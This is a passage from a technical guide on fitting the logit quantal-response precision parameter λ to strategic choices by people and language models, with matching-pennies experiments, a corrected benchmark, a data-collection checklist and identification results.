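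Friedman and Ward (2019), in *Stochastic Choice and Noisy Beliefs in Games*, measured noise in actions and noise in beliefs separately. They varied the payoffs in a family of asymmetric two-player games and recorded what people did and what they expected their opponents to do. Both kinds of noise mattered, but people also departed systematically from the axioms of QRE, which govern how actions follow from beliefs, and from those of noisy belief equilibrium, which govern how beliefs follow from opponents' behaviour. A modified cognitive hierarchy with risk aversion described the data well. The estimates also suggest that the player with the more lopsided payoffs reasoned with more sophistication, so depth of reasoning may depend partly on a person's role in the game.

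Asking players for their beliefs is the only way to tell such a player from one with accurate beliefs and noisy choices, and it works only if players act on the beliefs they state.

### One-shot, repeated and mixed play

Holt (2026), in *Stochastic game theory*, recommends using introspection models for games played once, learning models for early rounds, and equilibrium models once behaviour has settled.

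Noisy introspection is a good default for one-shot play. It doesn't require λ to be common knowledge, gives one prediction per game and performed well in the 11–20 study. A language model given a game in a fresh prompt, with no record of earlier rounds, is playing a one-shot game. The analyst should check whether the prediction holds when the list of actions changes, and should report the number of steps or the value of t along with λ.

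QRE suits repeated play with feedback. It also suits two programs that have trained against each other for a long time, but only while they play each other. If choice frequencies are still drifting, no equilibrium model is appropriate, and a λ averaged over all the rounds will combine confused early play with more skilled later play.

A model of a mixed population needs a distribution of λ. Heterogeneous QRE is reasonable if the players have had time to learn the mix of players, and truncated QRE if they probably underestimate one another. Researchers have fitted truncated QRE to 22 language models. Analysts should be slow to treat a player's estimated level as a lasting trait. Georganas, Healy and Weber estimated people's levels of reasoning in two families of games and found no correlation between a person's level in one family and their level in the other. Knowing which of two people had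 the higher level in one family did not predict which would have the higher level in the other.

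## Collecting choices from a language model and finding the source of their randomness

To estimate λ, an analyst needs to know how often a player chooses each action. Studies of people usually get these frequencies from many subjects who each choose once or a few times, whereas an analyst studying a language model asks it the same question many times. The model's answers can vary for reasons unrelated to payoffs, and the fitted λ reflects all of this variation unless the data allow the analyst to separate the causes.

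### Six models play matching pennies

*Do Language Models Mix?*, by the economist Joshua Foster, has a design worth copying. Foster tested three open-weight models (Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning) and three commercial ones (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash). Each played asymmetric matching pennies at k = 2, 4 and 8, in both roles, with base prizes of $10, $100 and $1,000. The models made each decision in a new conversation. The prompt described a single choice against "another participant" and listed both players' earnings for every outcome. It did not tell the model to maximize its earnings or to randomize.

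Foster labeled the actions with three pairs of letters (J and F, K and Q, W and Z), assigning each pair both ways round and listing the actions in both orders, which made 12 versions of every prompt. The open-weight models answered each version 40 times and the commercial models 10 times.

The table shows the results when the models reasoned before answering.

| | Top, k = 4 | Top, k = 8 | Left, k = 4 | Left, k = 8 |
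|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 99.8% | 99.7% | 16.2% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3.8 | 99.4% | 99.4% | 2.3% | 1.6% |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 97.2% | 96.9% | 47.4% | 46.9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 98.6% | 95.0% | 19.4% | 16.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 97.8% | 97.5% | 33.6% | 23.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 63.9% | 98.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Nash equilibrium | 50% | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |

Foster measured Row's response to the prize as the slope of the probability of Top against the logarithm of k. The six slopes were between 0.33 and 0.36, whereas equilibrium predicts 0. At a slope of 0.35, raising k from 2 to 8 makes Top about 49 percentage points more likely. At k = 8, this own-payoff effect is about as large as in Holt and Goeree's experiment, where people chose Top 96% of the time.

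The models differed more as Column. Gemini's reasoning depended on its role. As Row, it usually predicted that Column would play Left often enough to make Top worthwhile, but as Column it predicted that Row would try for the big prize and chose Right. In level-k terms, it was at level 1 as Row and level 2 as Column, a difference that data from only one role would not have shown.

The open-weight models also played without reasoning, giving only a letter. In this mode, their Row slopes were 0.34 for Gemma, 0.12 for Qwen and 0.03 for Nemotron. Qwen played Left 52% of the time at k = 8, compared with 2% when it reasoned. Because the same weights play differently with and without reasoning, a single estimate of λ should not combine data from both modes.

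### Shares near one half without any mixing

At k = 2, the reasoning models playing as Row almost always chose whichever action came first in the prompt. Gemma did so in all 1,440 of its replies, Nemotron in 1,438 and Qwen in 1,432, and the commercial models did so in 348 to 355 of 360. Because half the prompts listed Top first, each model's overall share of Top was within about a point of 50%, as it would be if the model had chosen at random.

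The same thing can happen where payoffs do favour one action. Without reasoning, at k = 4 and a base prize of $100, Gemma always played Top when the prompt listed it first and never when it came second. The overall share of Top was exactly 50%, the Nash probability. As Column, Gemma played Left 39% of the time, which made Top the better action for Row. A logit fit to the overall share would therefore give λ = 0, or completely random choice, even though the order of the options determined every answer.

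A simple check is how often two replies to the same prompt agree. A player who mixes evenly between two actions agrees with itself half the time, whereas Gemma's reasoning replies as Row agreed at least 99% of the time at every k.

In repeated play, a model's choices can also be predictable even when it plays each action about half the time. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, had pairs of models play 50 rounds of matching pennies. The three larger models came close to 50–50 by alternating between the two actions, and in some runs at temperature zero one player won every round.

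### Choosing a mixture and carrying it out

A model that plays one action nearly all the time may have chosen the wrong mixture or may be unable to carry out the right one. To distinguish these cases, Foster removed the game and told each model to choose one letter with a given probability, from 1% to 99%, and the other letter otherwise. With reasoning, Gemma, Qwen, Haiku and Gemini chose the likelier letter every time the probabilities were unequal. Luna chose the less likely letter in 6 of 960 replies and Nemotron in 46 of 3,840.

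Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) found the same failure in GPT-4o, a much older model, in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*. When they asked it to output A with probability 70% and B with 30%, it output A in all 200 calls. On some of their tasks, the gap between the two highest token scores was over 14. Producing a 70–30 split from such a gap would require a temperature of about 17, but the maximum setting was 2. They traced part of the problem to the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. In one model family, OLMo-2, accuracy at this task fell at every stage of that training.

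Foster then offered the models a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1. In the task with given probabilities, they used it almost every time, and the average error fell from 15–19 percentage points to 1–3, close to what sampling error alone would produce. In the game, they had to decide for themselves whether to use it.

| | Decisions using the tool, k = 4 and 8 | Row slope with tool | Opponent's gain without tool | Opponent's gain with tool |
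|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 99% | 0.02 | 25.8% | −1.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 85% | 0.04 | 23.6% | 3.7% |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 94% | 0.02 | 56.2% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3.8 | 62% | 0.15 | 21.5% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62% | 0.19 | 15.9% | 6.6% |
| Gemma 4 | 7% | 0.35 | 24.1% | 11.1% |

The last two columns measure exploitability. Foster used half of the replies to each prompt to pick the opponent's best action and the other half to calculate how much that action earned relative to the opponent's equilibrium payoff. (The game is not zero-sum when k is above 2, so the opponent's gain need not equal the model's loss.) With the tool, the gains against Haiku and Luna were statistically indistinguishable from zero. Gemma hardly used the tool at k = 4 and 8. Nemotron used it but chose the wrong probabilities, playing Left 31% of the time at k = 8.

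### Token scores as utilities

With an open-weight model, an analyst can read the probability of each answer directly instead of estimating it from repeated replies. Buchanan and Foster did this for investment choices, treating the gap between the scores of the tokens "A" and "B" as a gap in utility.

They first had to remove the effect of position, so they showed each pair of portfolios twice, with the labels swapped the second time. Suppose A's score is 3 higher than B's when portfolio X is labeled A, and 1 higher when portfolio Y is labeled A. The preference for X over Y is half the difference between the two gaps, (3 − 1)/2 = 1, and the bonus for being labeled A is half their sum, (3 + 1)/2 = 2. This model would answer "A" both times, even though it prefers X.

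They then fitted the corrected gaps with the formula

gap = κ × (V(X) − V(Y)), where V = expected return − β × (expected return² + standard deviation²).

Here β measures risk aversion, and κ converts utility into token scores. At temperature 1, κ is the precision parameter. For the seven open-weight models, the formula explained between 89% and 98% of the variation in the gaps. All twelve models in the study were risk-averse. When the researchers trained one model towards a β of 0.0045, the method estimated it at 0.0046.

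The values of κ ranged from 0.04 for Llama 3.1 8B to 1.48 for Gemma 4. Suppose one portfolio has a 5% return with a standard deviation of 10%, and another has a 12% return with a standard deviation of 20%. The fitted formulas imply that both models prefer the second, but Gemma would choose it more than 99.9% of the time and Llama only 53%.

Position mattered most when the options were close. It decided none of the choices in which one portfolio was better on both return and risk, 14% of those with a real trade-off, and 42% of those in which the formula rated the two portfolios equal.

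The method does not carry over directly to models that reason before answering. Buchanan and Foster say they measure the preference a model has before it reasons. When they asked four small models to reason first and estimated the parameters again, κ rose in all four, by a factor of almost five for Llama 3.1 8B, while β rose in two and fell in two. The position effect became stronger in every model and changed direction in one. An analyst who wants λ for a reasoning model therefore has to estimate it from that model's final choices.

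### Which variation counts as payoff-sensitive error?

A language model's choices vary for at least four reasons, and only some of them fit the logit rule, under which a player is less likely to make an error that loses more payoff.

Token sampling fits logit quantal response when the answer is a single token and the token scores follow payoffs. λ should then fall in proportion as temperature rises. Foster varied the temperature for the open-weight models answering without reasoning. Raising it from 0.25 to 1.25 divides the gap between two token scores by five, so λ should also fall to a fifth. But Qwen's overall share of Top choices at k = 8 fell only from 77% to 65%. If we take Qwen's own frequency of Left as Row's belief, these shares imply that λ fell from 0.33 to 0.19, with the base prize as the unit of payoff. Much of the variation came from differences between prompts, which temperature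 does not control.

Presentation effects can look like payoff-sensitive error even when nothing is random. A model might add a bonus of 1 to the payoff of whichever option comes first and then always pick the higher total. It would choose the better option every time the payoff gap is above 1, but when the gap is below 1 it would do so only if that option came first, which is half the time in a balanced experiment. In the averaged data, errors would therefore become rarer as the payoff gap grows. Adding a position term to the logit formula solves this problem if the analyst recorded the order of the options with every choice.

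Different chains of reasoning are harder to represent. Foster read 20 of Haiku's replies as Column, ten choosing Left and ten choosing Right. The replies choosing Right mostly did so because Right has the larger probability in equilibrium. In the replies choosing Left, Haiku reasoned that Column earns the same either way in equilibrium, and broke the tie by picking the action with higher joint earnings. Haiku's 17% share of Left at k = 8 therefore reflects how often it sampled one argument instead of the other, even though the share is close to the equilibrium 12.5%. A logit model fitted against Haiku's own play as Row would treat every choice of Left as an error and give λ = 1.8. A mixture of player types, or a model with varying beliefs, would describe this behaviour better.

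When a player is truly indifferent between its options, as at k = 2, its choices don't help estimate λ, but they are still useful for measuring position effects because no payoff difference influences them.

Repeating one version of a prompt many times shows how much variation comes from sampling, and comparing versions shows how much comes from presentation. With an open-weight model, an analyst can also save a chain of reasoning and resample only the final answer letter. If the letter rarely changes, the randomness comes from the reasoning.

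### Games the model already knows

A model may also give a memorized answer to a game instead of working it out. Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested this with Qwen3.5-9B in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*. The model solved named textbook games perfectly. On unnamed zero-sum games with random payoffs, its success rate was 34% with two actions per player, 18% with three and 2% with five. A success meant that at least one of four answers had an exploitability below 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. Always choosing the action with the best worst-case payoff would have succeeded in 72% of the two-action games. When the model was shown solved examples, its success rate in those games fell from 34% to 10%.

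A λ fitted to the textbook games would have been extremely high and useless for predicting play in the other games. The result comes mostly from one small model that had to answer in a strict format, so it does not show that language models in general cannot compute equilibria. In the sample of replies that Foster read, Gemma and Qwen always worked out the matching pennies equilibrium correctly.

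Stronger models may recognize a well-known experiment by its payoffs, even when the labels are neutral letters. At the $100 base prize, Goeree or Holt, who ran the original study, appeared in Gemini's reasoning summaries for 42% of its replies as Row at k = 4 and 27% at k = 8. A model that recognizes the study could be reproducing published results, so a resemblance to human play is hard to interpret.

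Familiar labels can matter even more than familiar payoffs. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos had four older models play a prisoner's dilemma with actions called Cooperate and Defect. The three larger models cooperated in all 50 rounds when answering without reasoning, but stopped doing so when the actions had neutral labels. A logit rule applied round by round cannot produce this behaviour at any λ. It never gives the worse-paying action a probability above one half, and it depends only on payoffs, which the labels don't change.

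### A checklist for collecting the data

- Start every decision in a new conversation. When Foster showed the models their earlier choices and asked for a 50–50 mix, five of the six switched letters in 80% to 99% of consecutive decisions. All 48 of Gemma's ten-choice sequences contained exactly five of each letter. Standard estimation methods assume independent choices, which these are not.
- Use several pairs of neutral letters, and balance both their assignment to actions and the order of the options. One pair is not enough. Without reasoning, Nemotron chose an action 48 points more often when its letter was Z than when it was W.
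- Repeat each version of the prompt. With 480 replies per game and role, the margin of error on a share near one half is about 4.5 percentage points, and with 120 it is about 9.
- Vary the relative payoffs, because a single game may fit several values of λ. Vary their scale separately. If λ were fixed per dollar, a tenfold rise in every prize should have made choices much sharper, but Foster found that it moved no model's average share by more than 4.4 points. It therefore makes sense to measure payoffs in units of the base prize.
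- Collect choices in both roles, so that the analyst can compare each player's choices with how the opponent actually plays.
- Generate new payoff matrices, and keep textbook games only for comparison.
- Record the model version, temperature, reasoning mode and full text of every reply, including unusable ones. Turn off top-k and top-p, which make a model look more precise. High temperatures produce many invalid replies, about 15% for Qwen at 1.5, and Foster excluded any temperature at which more than 5% were invalid.
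- If the question is which mixture a model would choose, ask for the probabilities as well. Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o could describe distributions almost perfectly in a single reply, even though it could not sample from them. Stated probabilities should go into a separate data set, because a model without a randomizer may never play them.

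## Fitting the precision parameter and checking the fit

Once an analyst has counted how often a player chose each action, estimating λ takes a few lines of code. The usual method is maximum likelihood. For each candidate λ, a program computes how probable the observed choices would be under the logit rule, and it reports the λ that makes them most probable. It works with the logarithm of this probability,

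log L(λ) = Σ nᵢ(a) log σᵢ(a | λ),

where nᵢ(a) is the number of times player i chose action a, σᵢ(a | λ) is the probability that the logit rule gives to that action, and the sum runs over all players and actions. To compute σ, the analyst has to supply the payoffs and the opponents' behaviour. An error in either changes λ, and the program gives no warning.

### A worked example

Suppose that in matching pennies with k = 8, Row plays Top in 168 of 200 choices (84%) and Column plays Left in 66 of 200 (33%). With two actions, the logit rule gives λ as the log odds of choosing the better action, divided by that action's payoff advantage.

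- **Row.** Top's advantage is 8 × 0.33 − 1 = 1.64. The odds of Top are 0.84/0.16 = 5.25, with a logarithm of 1.66, so λ = 1.66/1.64 = 1.01.
- **Column.** Right's advantage is 2 × 0.84 − 1 = 0.68. The odds of Right are 0.67/0.33 = 2.03, with a logarithm of 0.71, so λ = 0.71/0.68 = 1.04.

Maximizing the likelihood of both players' choices together gives λ = 1.02.

Like any λ, these values depend on the payoff units. If the analyst states the same payoffs in units a tenth as large, Row's prize becomes 80 and λ falls to 0.10. If the base prize is $100, a λ of 1 per base prize equals 0.01 per dollar.

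### Observed frequencies or a solved equilibrium

The calculation above took the observed 33% and 84% as the players' beliefs about each other. We could instead solve for the QRE at each candidate λ and compare its probabilities with the data. Here that also gives λ = 1.02, because the data lie almost exactly on the path of QREs. Bland and Turocy prove that the two methods agree whenever the observed frequencies form a logit QRE. Otherwise they can differ a lot, as in the matching pennies data that Ochs collected from people in 1995.

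| Rounds | λ from solved equilibrium | λ from observed frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 1.86 | 1.01 |
| 17–32 | 1.57 | 1.52 |
| 33–48 | 3.31 | 3.34 |
| 49–52 | ∞ | 0 |

In the last four rounds, Row's play was outside the range that logit QRE allows, so the best-fitting point on the path was the Nash equilibrium at its end, where λ is infinite and choices are perfectly precise. The other method sets λ so that the players' predicted total payoff matches what they earned at the observed frequencies. In those same rounds they earned slightly less than they would have by choosing at random, so this method estimated λ as 0, which means completely random play.

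In large games, using observed frequencies is quicker than solving for an equilibrium, and it makes sense when the analyst knows how a model's actual opponents played. Unlike a solved equilibrium, it cannot predict play in a new game without data from that game. It is worth running both methods, because if their estimates are far apart, play is probably not close to any logit QRE. Gambit's logit_estimate function can use either method. It needs counts instead of percentages, because the log-likelihood depends on the number of observed choices.

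### When the two roles give different estimates

Using a single λ for both players assumes that they are equally precise, and fitting each role separately tests this. The table shows these separate fits for the six reasoning models in *Do Language Models Mix?* at k = 8, and for the people in Holt and Goeree's one-shot experiment. Payoffs are in units of the base prize, and each row sets the player's belief to how the same model or group played in the other role.

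| | λ as Row | λ as Column |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 33 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3.8 | 0 | 4.2 |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 1.3 | 0.13 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 8.8 | 1.8 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4.3 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0 | ∞ |
| People | 11 | 1.8 |

If two different players produced such a gap, one of them could be more precise. Here the same model played both roles, so it is more likely that the analyst assumed the wrong beliefs or payoffs.

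GPT-6 Luna's estimated λ is 4.3 as Row and 1.3 as Column, and a mistaken belief about Column's play could explain the gap. If Luna as Row expected Left half the time, instead of the 23% it actually played as Column, Top's advantage would be 3 instead of 0.85, and λ as Row would fall to 1.2. But the same belief doesn't fit Luna's play at k = 4. Top's advantage there would be 1, so λ = 1.2 predicts Top 77% of the time, while Luna played it 97.8% of the time.

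### Intervals and estimates of zero

An estimate of λ needs a confidence interval, but the simplest formula makes the interval too narrow because it treats the opponent's frequencies as exact. In the worked example, that formula gives a 95% interval of 0.81 to 1.22. Top's advantage is 8 times Column's share of Left, minus 1, so a sampling error of 3 percentage points in that share changes the advantage by 0.24. Allowing for this error widens the interval to about 0.64 to 1.40. A bootstrap accounts for it automatically because it resamples the data and recalculates the payoffs and λ for each new sample. It should resample whole groups of related choices, such as all the rounds of one repeated game, because choices within a group are not independent.

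Maximum likelihood often puts λ at exactly 0, the lowest value the model allows, where the usual interval of plus or minus two standard errors doesn't work. The analyst can instead report a 95% upper confidence bound, the λ at which the log-likelihood is 1.35 below its maximum. If a player splits 200 choices evenly between two actions although one is better by 0.68, the estimate is 0 and the upper bound is 0.34, which is informative. If the action is better by only 0.068, the bound is 3.4, and the data are consistent with anything from random to quite precise play.

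A fitted λ of 0 can come from a player who mostly chose the worse action, as well as from one who chose at random. In the table above, Qwen's λ as Row is 0, although it played Top 99.4% of the time. Bottom was the better action against Qwen's own play as Column. A logit player never plays the worse of two actions more often than the better one, so the closest fit to Qwen's behaviour is an even split, at λ = 0.

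### Simulated players and held-out choices

A parameter-recovery test checks the estimation method. The analyst picks a value of λ, simulates players who follow the model, runs the estimator on their choices, and checks whether the estimate matches the original value. *Quantal Response Equilibrium as a Measure of Strategic Sophistication* (Pechon-Elkins and Chun, 2026) ran this test for a benchmark of language models. With 18 or more games per model, the estimates were close to the true values on average. When the true λ was 0, between 52% and 79% of the simulations gave an estimate of exactly 0. High values were harder to measure because a precise player rarely makes the errors that reveal its λ. In one game, each play provided 19% as much information at λ = 2.5 as at λ = 1, which makes the interval around the estimate about 2.3 times as wide.

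A recovery test can't reveal that the payoffs are wrong or that the recorded choices are not real choices, because the simulated players are built on the analyst's assumptions. Predicting held-out choices is a better test of those assumptions. The analyst fits λ on some of the games and scores the model's predictions on the rest, keeping all the rounds of a game on the same side of the split. The analyst should compare this score with a baseline's. The obvious baseline is a constant rate, which predicts that the player will choose each action as often as it did in the fitting data.

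### A benchmark and its retractions

The first version of the benchmark paper shows how an estimate of λ can look careful and still be wrong. Pechon-Elkins and Chun had seven language models, all now superseded, play 1,855 games to measure how well the models reason about other players. The paper reported λ with intervals for two of the games and compared the results with human values of 1.0 to 2.5 from the experimental literature.

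The first game, Strategic Claim, lasts ten rounds. In each round, each player privately draws a number from 1 to 6, claims to hold that number or a higher one, and sets a threshold. They challenge the opponent's claim if it is at or above that threshold. An unchallenged honest claim earns its own value, and an unchallenged bluff earns 2 more than the claim. A caught bluff costs the bluffer 4 and earns the challenger 3, while challenging an honest claim costs the challenger 2. The fitted λ ranged from 0.05 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini to 0.61 (0.52 to 0.70) for GPT-4o-mini. In the second game, a repeated prisoner's dilemma, Kimi K2 had a λ of 1.10 (1.00 to 1.20) and every other model had 0.01. The paper took this as a sign that Kimi K2, which reasons at length before answering, was the only strategic player.

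In fact, Kimi K2 used up its token allowance on hidden reasoning and returned an empty reply 78% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma. The program that read the replies (the parser) recorded each empty reply as a defection, which is enough to produce a fairly high λ. Against an opponent who cooperates 90% of the time, defecting earns 1.9 points more per round, so a player who defects in 78% of rounds has a λ of 0.67 even if all those defections are blank messages. Pechon-Elkins and Chun withdrew the estimate of 1.10 and their interpretation of it.

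The same fault affected other results. In Strategic Claim, 99.5% of Kimi K2's replies and 86% of GPT-5-mini's were empty, and the parser's default made both models appear to hardly ever bluff. In a word-matching game, the parser recorded the placeholder "word" so often that it became the second most common word on which pairs "agreed". That game could not have ranked the models anyway, because its scoring always gave both players the same result.

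*Do Language Models Mix?* dealt with a similar problem by discarding invalid replies and asking again. Qwen at first ran out of tokens in 285 of 3,024 replies, nearly all of them at k = 4 and k = 8. If Foster had only replaced those replies in this way, the data would have left out the choices Qwen would have made after its longest reasoning. Doubling the token limit reduced the number of unfinished replies to 7 of 8,648.

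The models that did answer in the prisoner's dilemma cooperated in 85% to 99.5% of rounds. Cooperation has a lower payoff in any single round, so the logit rule's best fit to these choices was nearly random play, with λ close to zero. The first version had reported 0.01 instead of 0 because it combined the data with a prior, a distribution of λ assumed before seeing any choices. That prior had zero density at λ = 0, so the intervals could never include it.

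In the analysis of Strategic Claim, the payoff function used to fit λ also did not match the game, and the equilibrium was wrong. The first version gave an equilibrium bluff rate of 34% for players holding 1, 2 or 3, but corrected calculations gave two thirds. The models' average bluff rate fell from 52% in the first two rounds to 35% in the last two. The paper had presented this as learning to play the equilibrium, but the models were moving away from the corrected rate.

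A simple check of whether a player could gain by changing strategy would have exposed the false equilibrium, in which players challenge every claim of 5 or 6 and no lower claim. A player holding 1 could claim 4 without being challenged and earn 6, compared with −0.43 from following the supposed equilibrium strategy. The first version mentioned this gain of 6.4 points, in a game where a claim can earn at most 8, but called the strategy an approximation and kept 34% as its target.

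### What remained after the corrections

Pechon-Elkins and Chun then estimated λ again from complete records, with bootstrap intervals for estimates above zero and upper bounds for the rest. For GPT-4o-mini in Strategic Claim, the likelihood still has a clear peak at a λ above zero. For several other combinations of model and game, the likelihood is highest at λ = 0 and falls as λ increases, so the data support only an upper bound.

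They also tested how well QRE predicts whether a player holding 1, 2 or 3 will bluff. They fitted each rule on 70% of the games and scored it on the other 30%, using five different splits. The table converts their scores into the geometric mean of the probabilities that each rule gave to the model's actual choices. A coin flip would score 50%. The table leaves out Kimi K2 and GPT-5-mini because of their empty replies.

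| Model | Bluff rate | Fitted constant rate | Constant rate of two thirds | QRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73% | 54% | 54% | 50% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 63% | 52% | 53% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71% | 54% | 54% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 29% | 55% | 41% | 50% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 11% | 70% | 36% | 50% |

QRE did no better than a coin flip, because on these decisions λ fell to zero for almost every model. GPT-4o-mini was easy to predict because it was honest 89% of the time, but its honesty did not vary with the payoff gaps as the logit rule requires. A constant rate, which ignores payoffs, did at least as well as every game-theoretic rule. The equilibrium's overall rate of two thirds was about right for three models, but its predictions about which numbers players bluff on were wrong for all of them. Claude Haiku, for example, bluffed on 50% of its 1s, 82% of its 2s and 88%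 of its 3s, although a player with a low number has more to gain from bluffing.

This is a reason to be cautious about the largest published set of similar estimates. In *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation*, Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025) fitted truncated QRE to 22 language models and found that GPT-o3-mini, GPT-o1 and DeepSeek-R1 led in most games. Pechon-Elkins and Chun warn that when a study compares only equilibrium-based models and does not check for invalid replies, differences in fit may reflect a general bias toward one action or software faults.

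The corrections also overturned the result of a wording test. The first version replaced the words "claim" and "challenge" with formal or minimal descriptions of the same payoffs, and reported that bluffing stopped completely in both models tested. In the corrected results, changing the wording raised GPT-4o-mini's bluff rate from 0.08 to about 0.65, while Claude Haiku's stayed near 0.59. Because the payoffs were the same, no fixed λ can account for GPT-4o-mini's change. A λ fitted under one wording may therefore be useless under another, and this has to be tested for each model.

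### Checks for a published λ

- **Find the share of invalid replies for each model and game, and what the software did with them.** If it filled in a default action, set that λ aside. If it dropped the replies, check whether they were concentrated in particular games.
- **Multiply λ by a typical payoff gap.** A product of 1 means that the better of two actions gets 73% of the choices, and a product of 3 means 95%. Compare λ with a human value only if the game is the same and the payoffs are in the same units.
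- **Recalculate one prediction by hand from the game's rules and the reported λ.** This can expose a wrong payoff function.
- **Look for a profitable deviation from any stated equilibrium.**
- **Find out where the beliefs came from.** The paper should say whether it used observed frequencies or a solved equilibrium, and ideally give both estimates.
- **Ask for separate estimates for each role and each game.** A single combined λ can hide values as far apart as 0 and infinity.
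- **Compare any λ near zero with the raw choice frequencies.** If the player nearly always picks the same action, it isn't choosing at random, and the assumed payoffs or beliefs are probably wrong.
- **Look for a held-out comparison with a constant rate.** Without one, a good fit may show only that the model likes one action.
- **Check whether λ survives a change of wording.** If it does not, it applies only to the prompt that produced it.

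## Reading a fitted precision parameter

Even when the replies are valid and the payoff function is correct, an estimate of λ can be interpreted in several ways. It might only summarize one set of choices, which requires just a good fit. It might describe a lasting trait of the agent, in which case the trait must also show up in games that the analyst did not use for the fit. It might even measure how rational the agent is, but only if the payoffs in the formula are the ones the agent was actually pursuing. A good fit means little, however, if the theory could have fitted any data.

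### A theory that fits any single game

Haile and colleagues proved that structural QRE, in which private shocks averaging zero change each player's payoffs, can fit any choice frequencies in a single game, as long as every action has positive probability. More data from the same game therefore can't rule the model out.

Suppose that in matching pennies with k = 8, Row plays Top only 20% of the time and Column plays Left 50% of the time. Top's expected payoff exceeds Bottom's by 8 × 0.5 − 1 = 3, so Row chooses a much worse action 80% of the time. Payoff shocks can explain this if Top has no shock and Bottom's shock is +4 with probability 80% and −16 with probability 20%. Bottom's shock averages zero, and Row prefers Bottom whenever it is +4. For Column, Left's advantage is 1 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.6, so if the shock to Right is equally likely to be +1 or −1, Column chooses Right half the time. Both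 players have correct beliefs and maximize their payoffs after the shocks, so this odd behaviour is a structural QRE.

Requiring both actions to have the same shock distribution doesn't prevent this if the shocks can be correlated. Let both of Row's shocks be uniform between −10 and 10. Bottom's shock is always 4 higher than Top's, except that a value above 10 wraps round to the bottom of the range. Bottom's shock is then 4 higher in 80% of cases and 16 lower in the rest, so Row again plays Bottom 80% of the time. (Both constructions follow examples by Goeree and colleagues.)

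### What regular QRE rules out

Goeree and colleagues accept the theorem but regard such shocks as economically meaningless. They reply with regular QRE, whose monotonicity axiom requires players to choose better actions more often than worse ones. The axiom excludes the example above. At k = 8, it leaves the same rectangle as M equilibrium, which covers 3/16 of all possible combinations. At k = 2, it leaves only 50–50 play by both players.

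Logit QRE with one λ for both players excludes much more, because its predictions lie on a single curve through that rectangle. But Goeree and colleagues show that if each player can have a different λ, any point inside the rectangle can be fitted exactly. The separate estimates for Row and Column in the previous section therefore can't confirm the logit formula.

Adding actions usually makes the theory easier to refute, but not always. McKelvey and Palfrey studied a three-action game in which a single shared λ can match almost any split between two of the actions, as long as the Nash equilibrium action is the more common one. Haile and colleagues recommend simulating the whole range of possible predictions before treating a good fit as evidence.

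Predicting how play changes between games requires an assumption about how the noise changes. The simplest is invariance, meaning that the distribution of shocks stays the same when the payoffs change. An analyst who uses a λ from one game in another is assuming invariance.

### Does λ carry over to other games?

One way to test this is to multiply all the payoffs by the same number. Under the logit rule, quadrupling the payoffs has the same effect as quadrupling λ. In matching pennies with k = 8, raising λ from 0.5 to 2 lowers Column's probability of Left from 43% to 22%. *The Effects of Payoff Magnitude and Heterogeneity on Behavior in 2x2 Games* (McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber, 2000) tested such predictions with people and found little support for them. A version of QRE that let players differ in λ fitted the data significantly better. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, the language models' play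 also barely changed when every prize rose tenfold.

If noise grows with the stakes, dividing payoffs by some typical amount should make λ more comparable between games, but the result depends on the divisor. In Holt and Goeree's one-shot experiment, the fitted λ was 11 for people playing Row and 1.8 for people playing Column, with payoffs in units of the base prize. Row's payoffs range over 7 units and Column's over 1. Dividing each player's payoffs by their range leaves Column's λ at 1.8 but raises Row's to nearly 80, so the two estimates end up further apart.

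In most human studies, analysts estimate a new λ for each version of a game, as Haile and colleagues note. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey tested the hypothesis that one noise distribution could explain all their auction data, and rejected it. Camerer, Ho and Chong also found that a fixed distribution predicted poorly across different games. In the traveller's dilemma, however, a single distribution explained how people's claims changed with the reward for undercutting.

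Buchanan and Foster ran a similar test on language models. They estimated κ, which equals λ at temperature 1, from two sets of investment choices, one picked for statistical efficiency and the other drawn at random. The prompt and the utility formula were the same for both sets, but κ was 7% to 47% higher in the random set for all seven open-weight models. A likely reason is that the efficient set contained larger differences between portfolios, and token scores may rise less than proportionally when differences are large. The ranking of the seven models by κ was identical in both sets, so within this one narrow task, κ is more reliable for ranking models than for predicting exact choice probabilities.

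### Pooling players with different λ

A single λ fitted to a mixed group also underestimates the group's average λ. *Homogeneity Bias in Models of Discrete Choice with Bounded Rationality* (Golman, 2011) proves that this always happens with two actions unless everyone is equally precise. If half the players have λ = 1 and half have λ = 3, the average is 2. The table shows the λ an analyst would estimate from their combined choices.

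| Payoff gap between the two actions | Share choosing the better action | Fitted λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55.0% | 2.00 |
| 1 | 84.2% | 1.67 |
| 3 | 97.6% | 1.24 |
| 10 | Nearly 100% | 1.07 |

When the payoff gap is small, the precise players' extra accuracy balances the others' errors, and the estimate is close to the average λ. When the gap is large, the precise players almost never make mistakes, so nearly all the errors come from the players with λ = 1 and the estimate moves towards 1.

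If players differ in precision, a single λ fitted to all of them falls when the analyst scales up the payoffs, even if no player's own λ has changed. This could explain part of the weak response to payoff size that McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber found, and why allowing for differences between players improved the fit. The same bias can arise with a single language model if it is more precise under some prompts than others. An analyst should therefore fit each version of the prompt separately before combining them.

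### Twenty-two models and thirteen games

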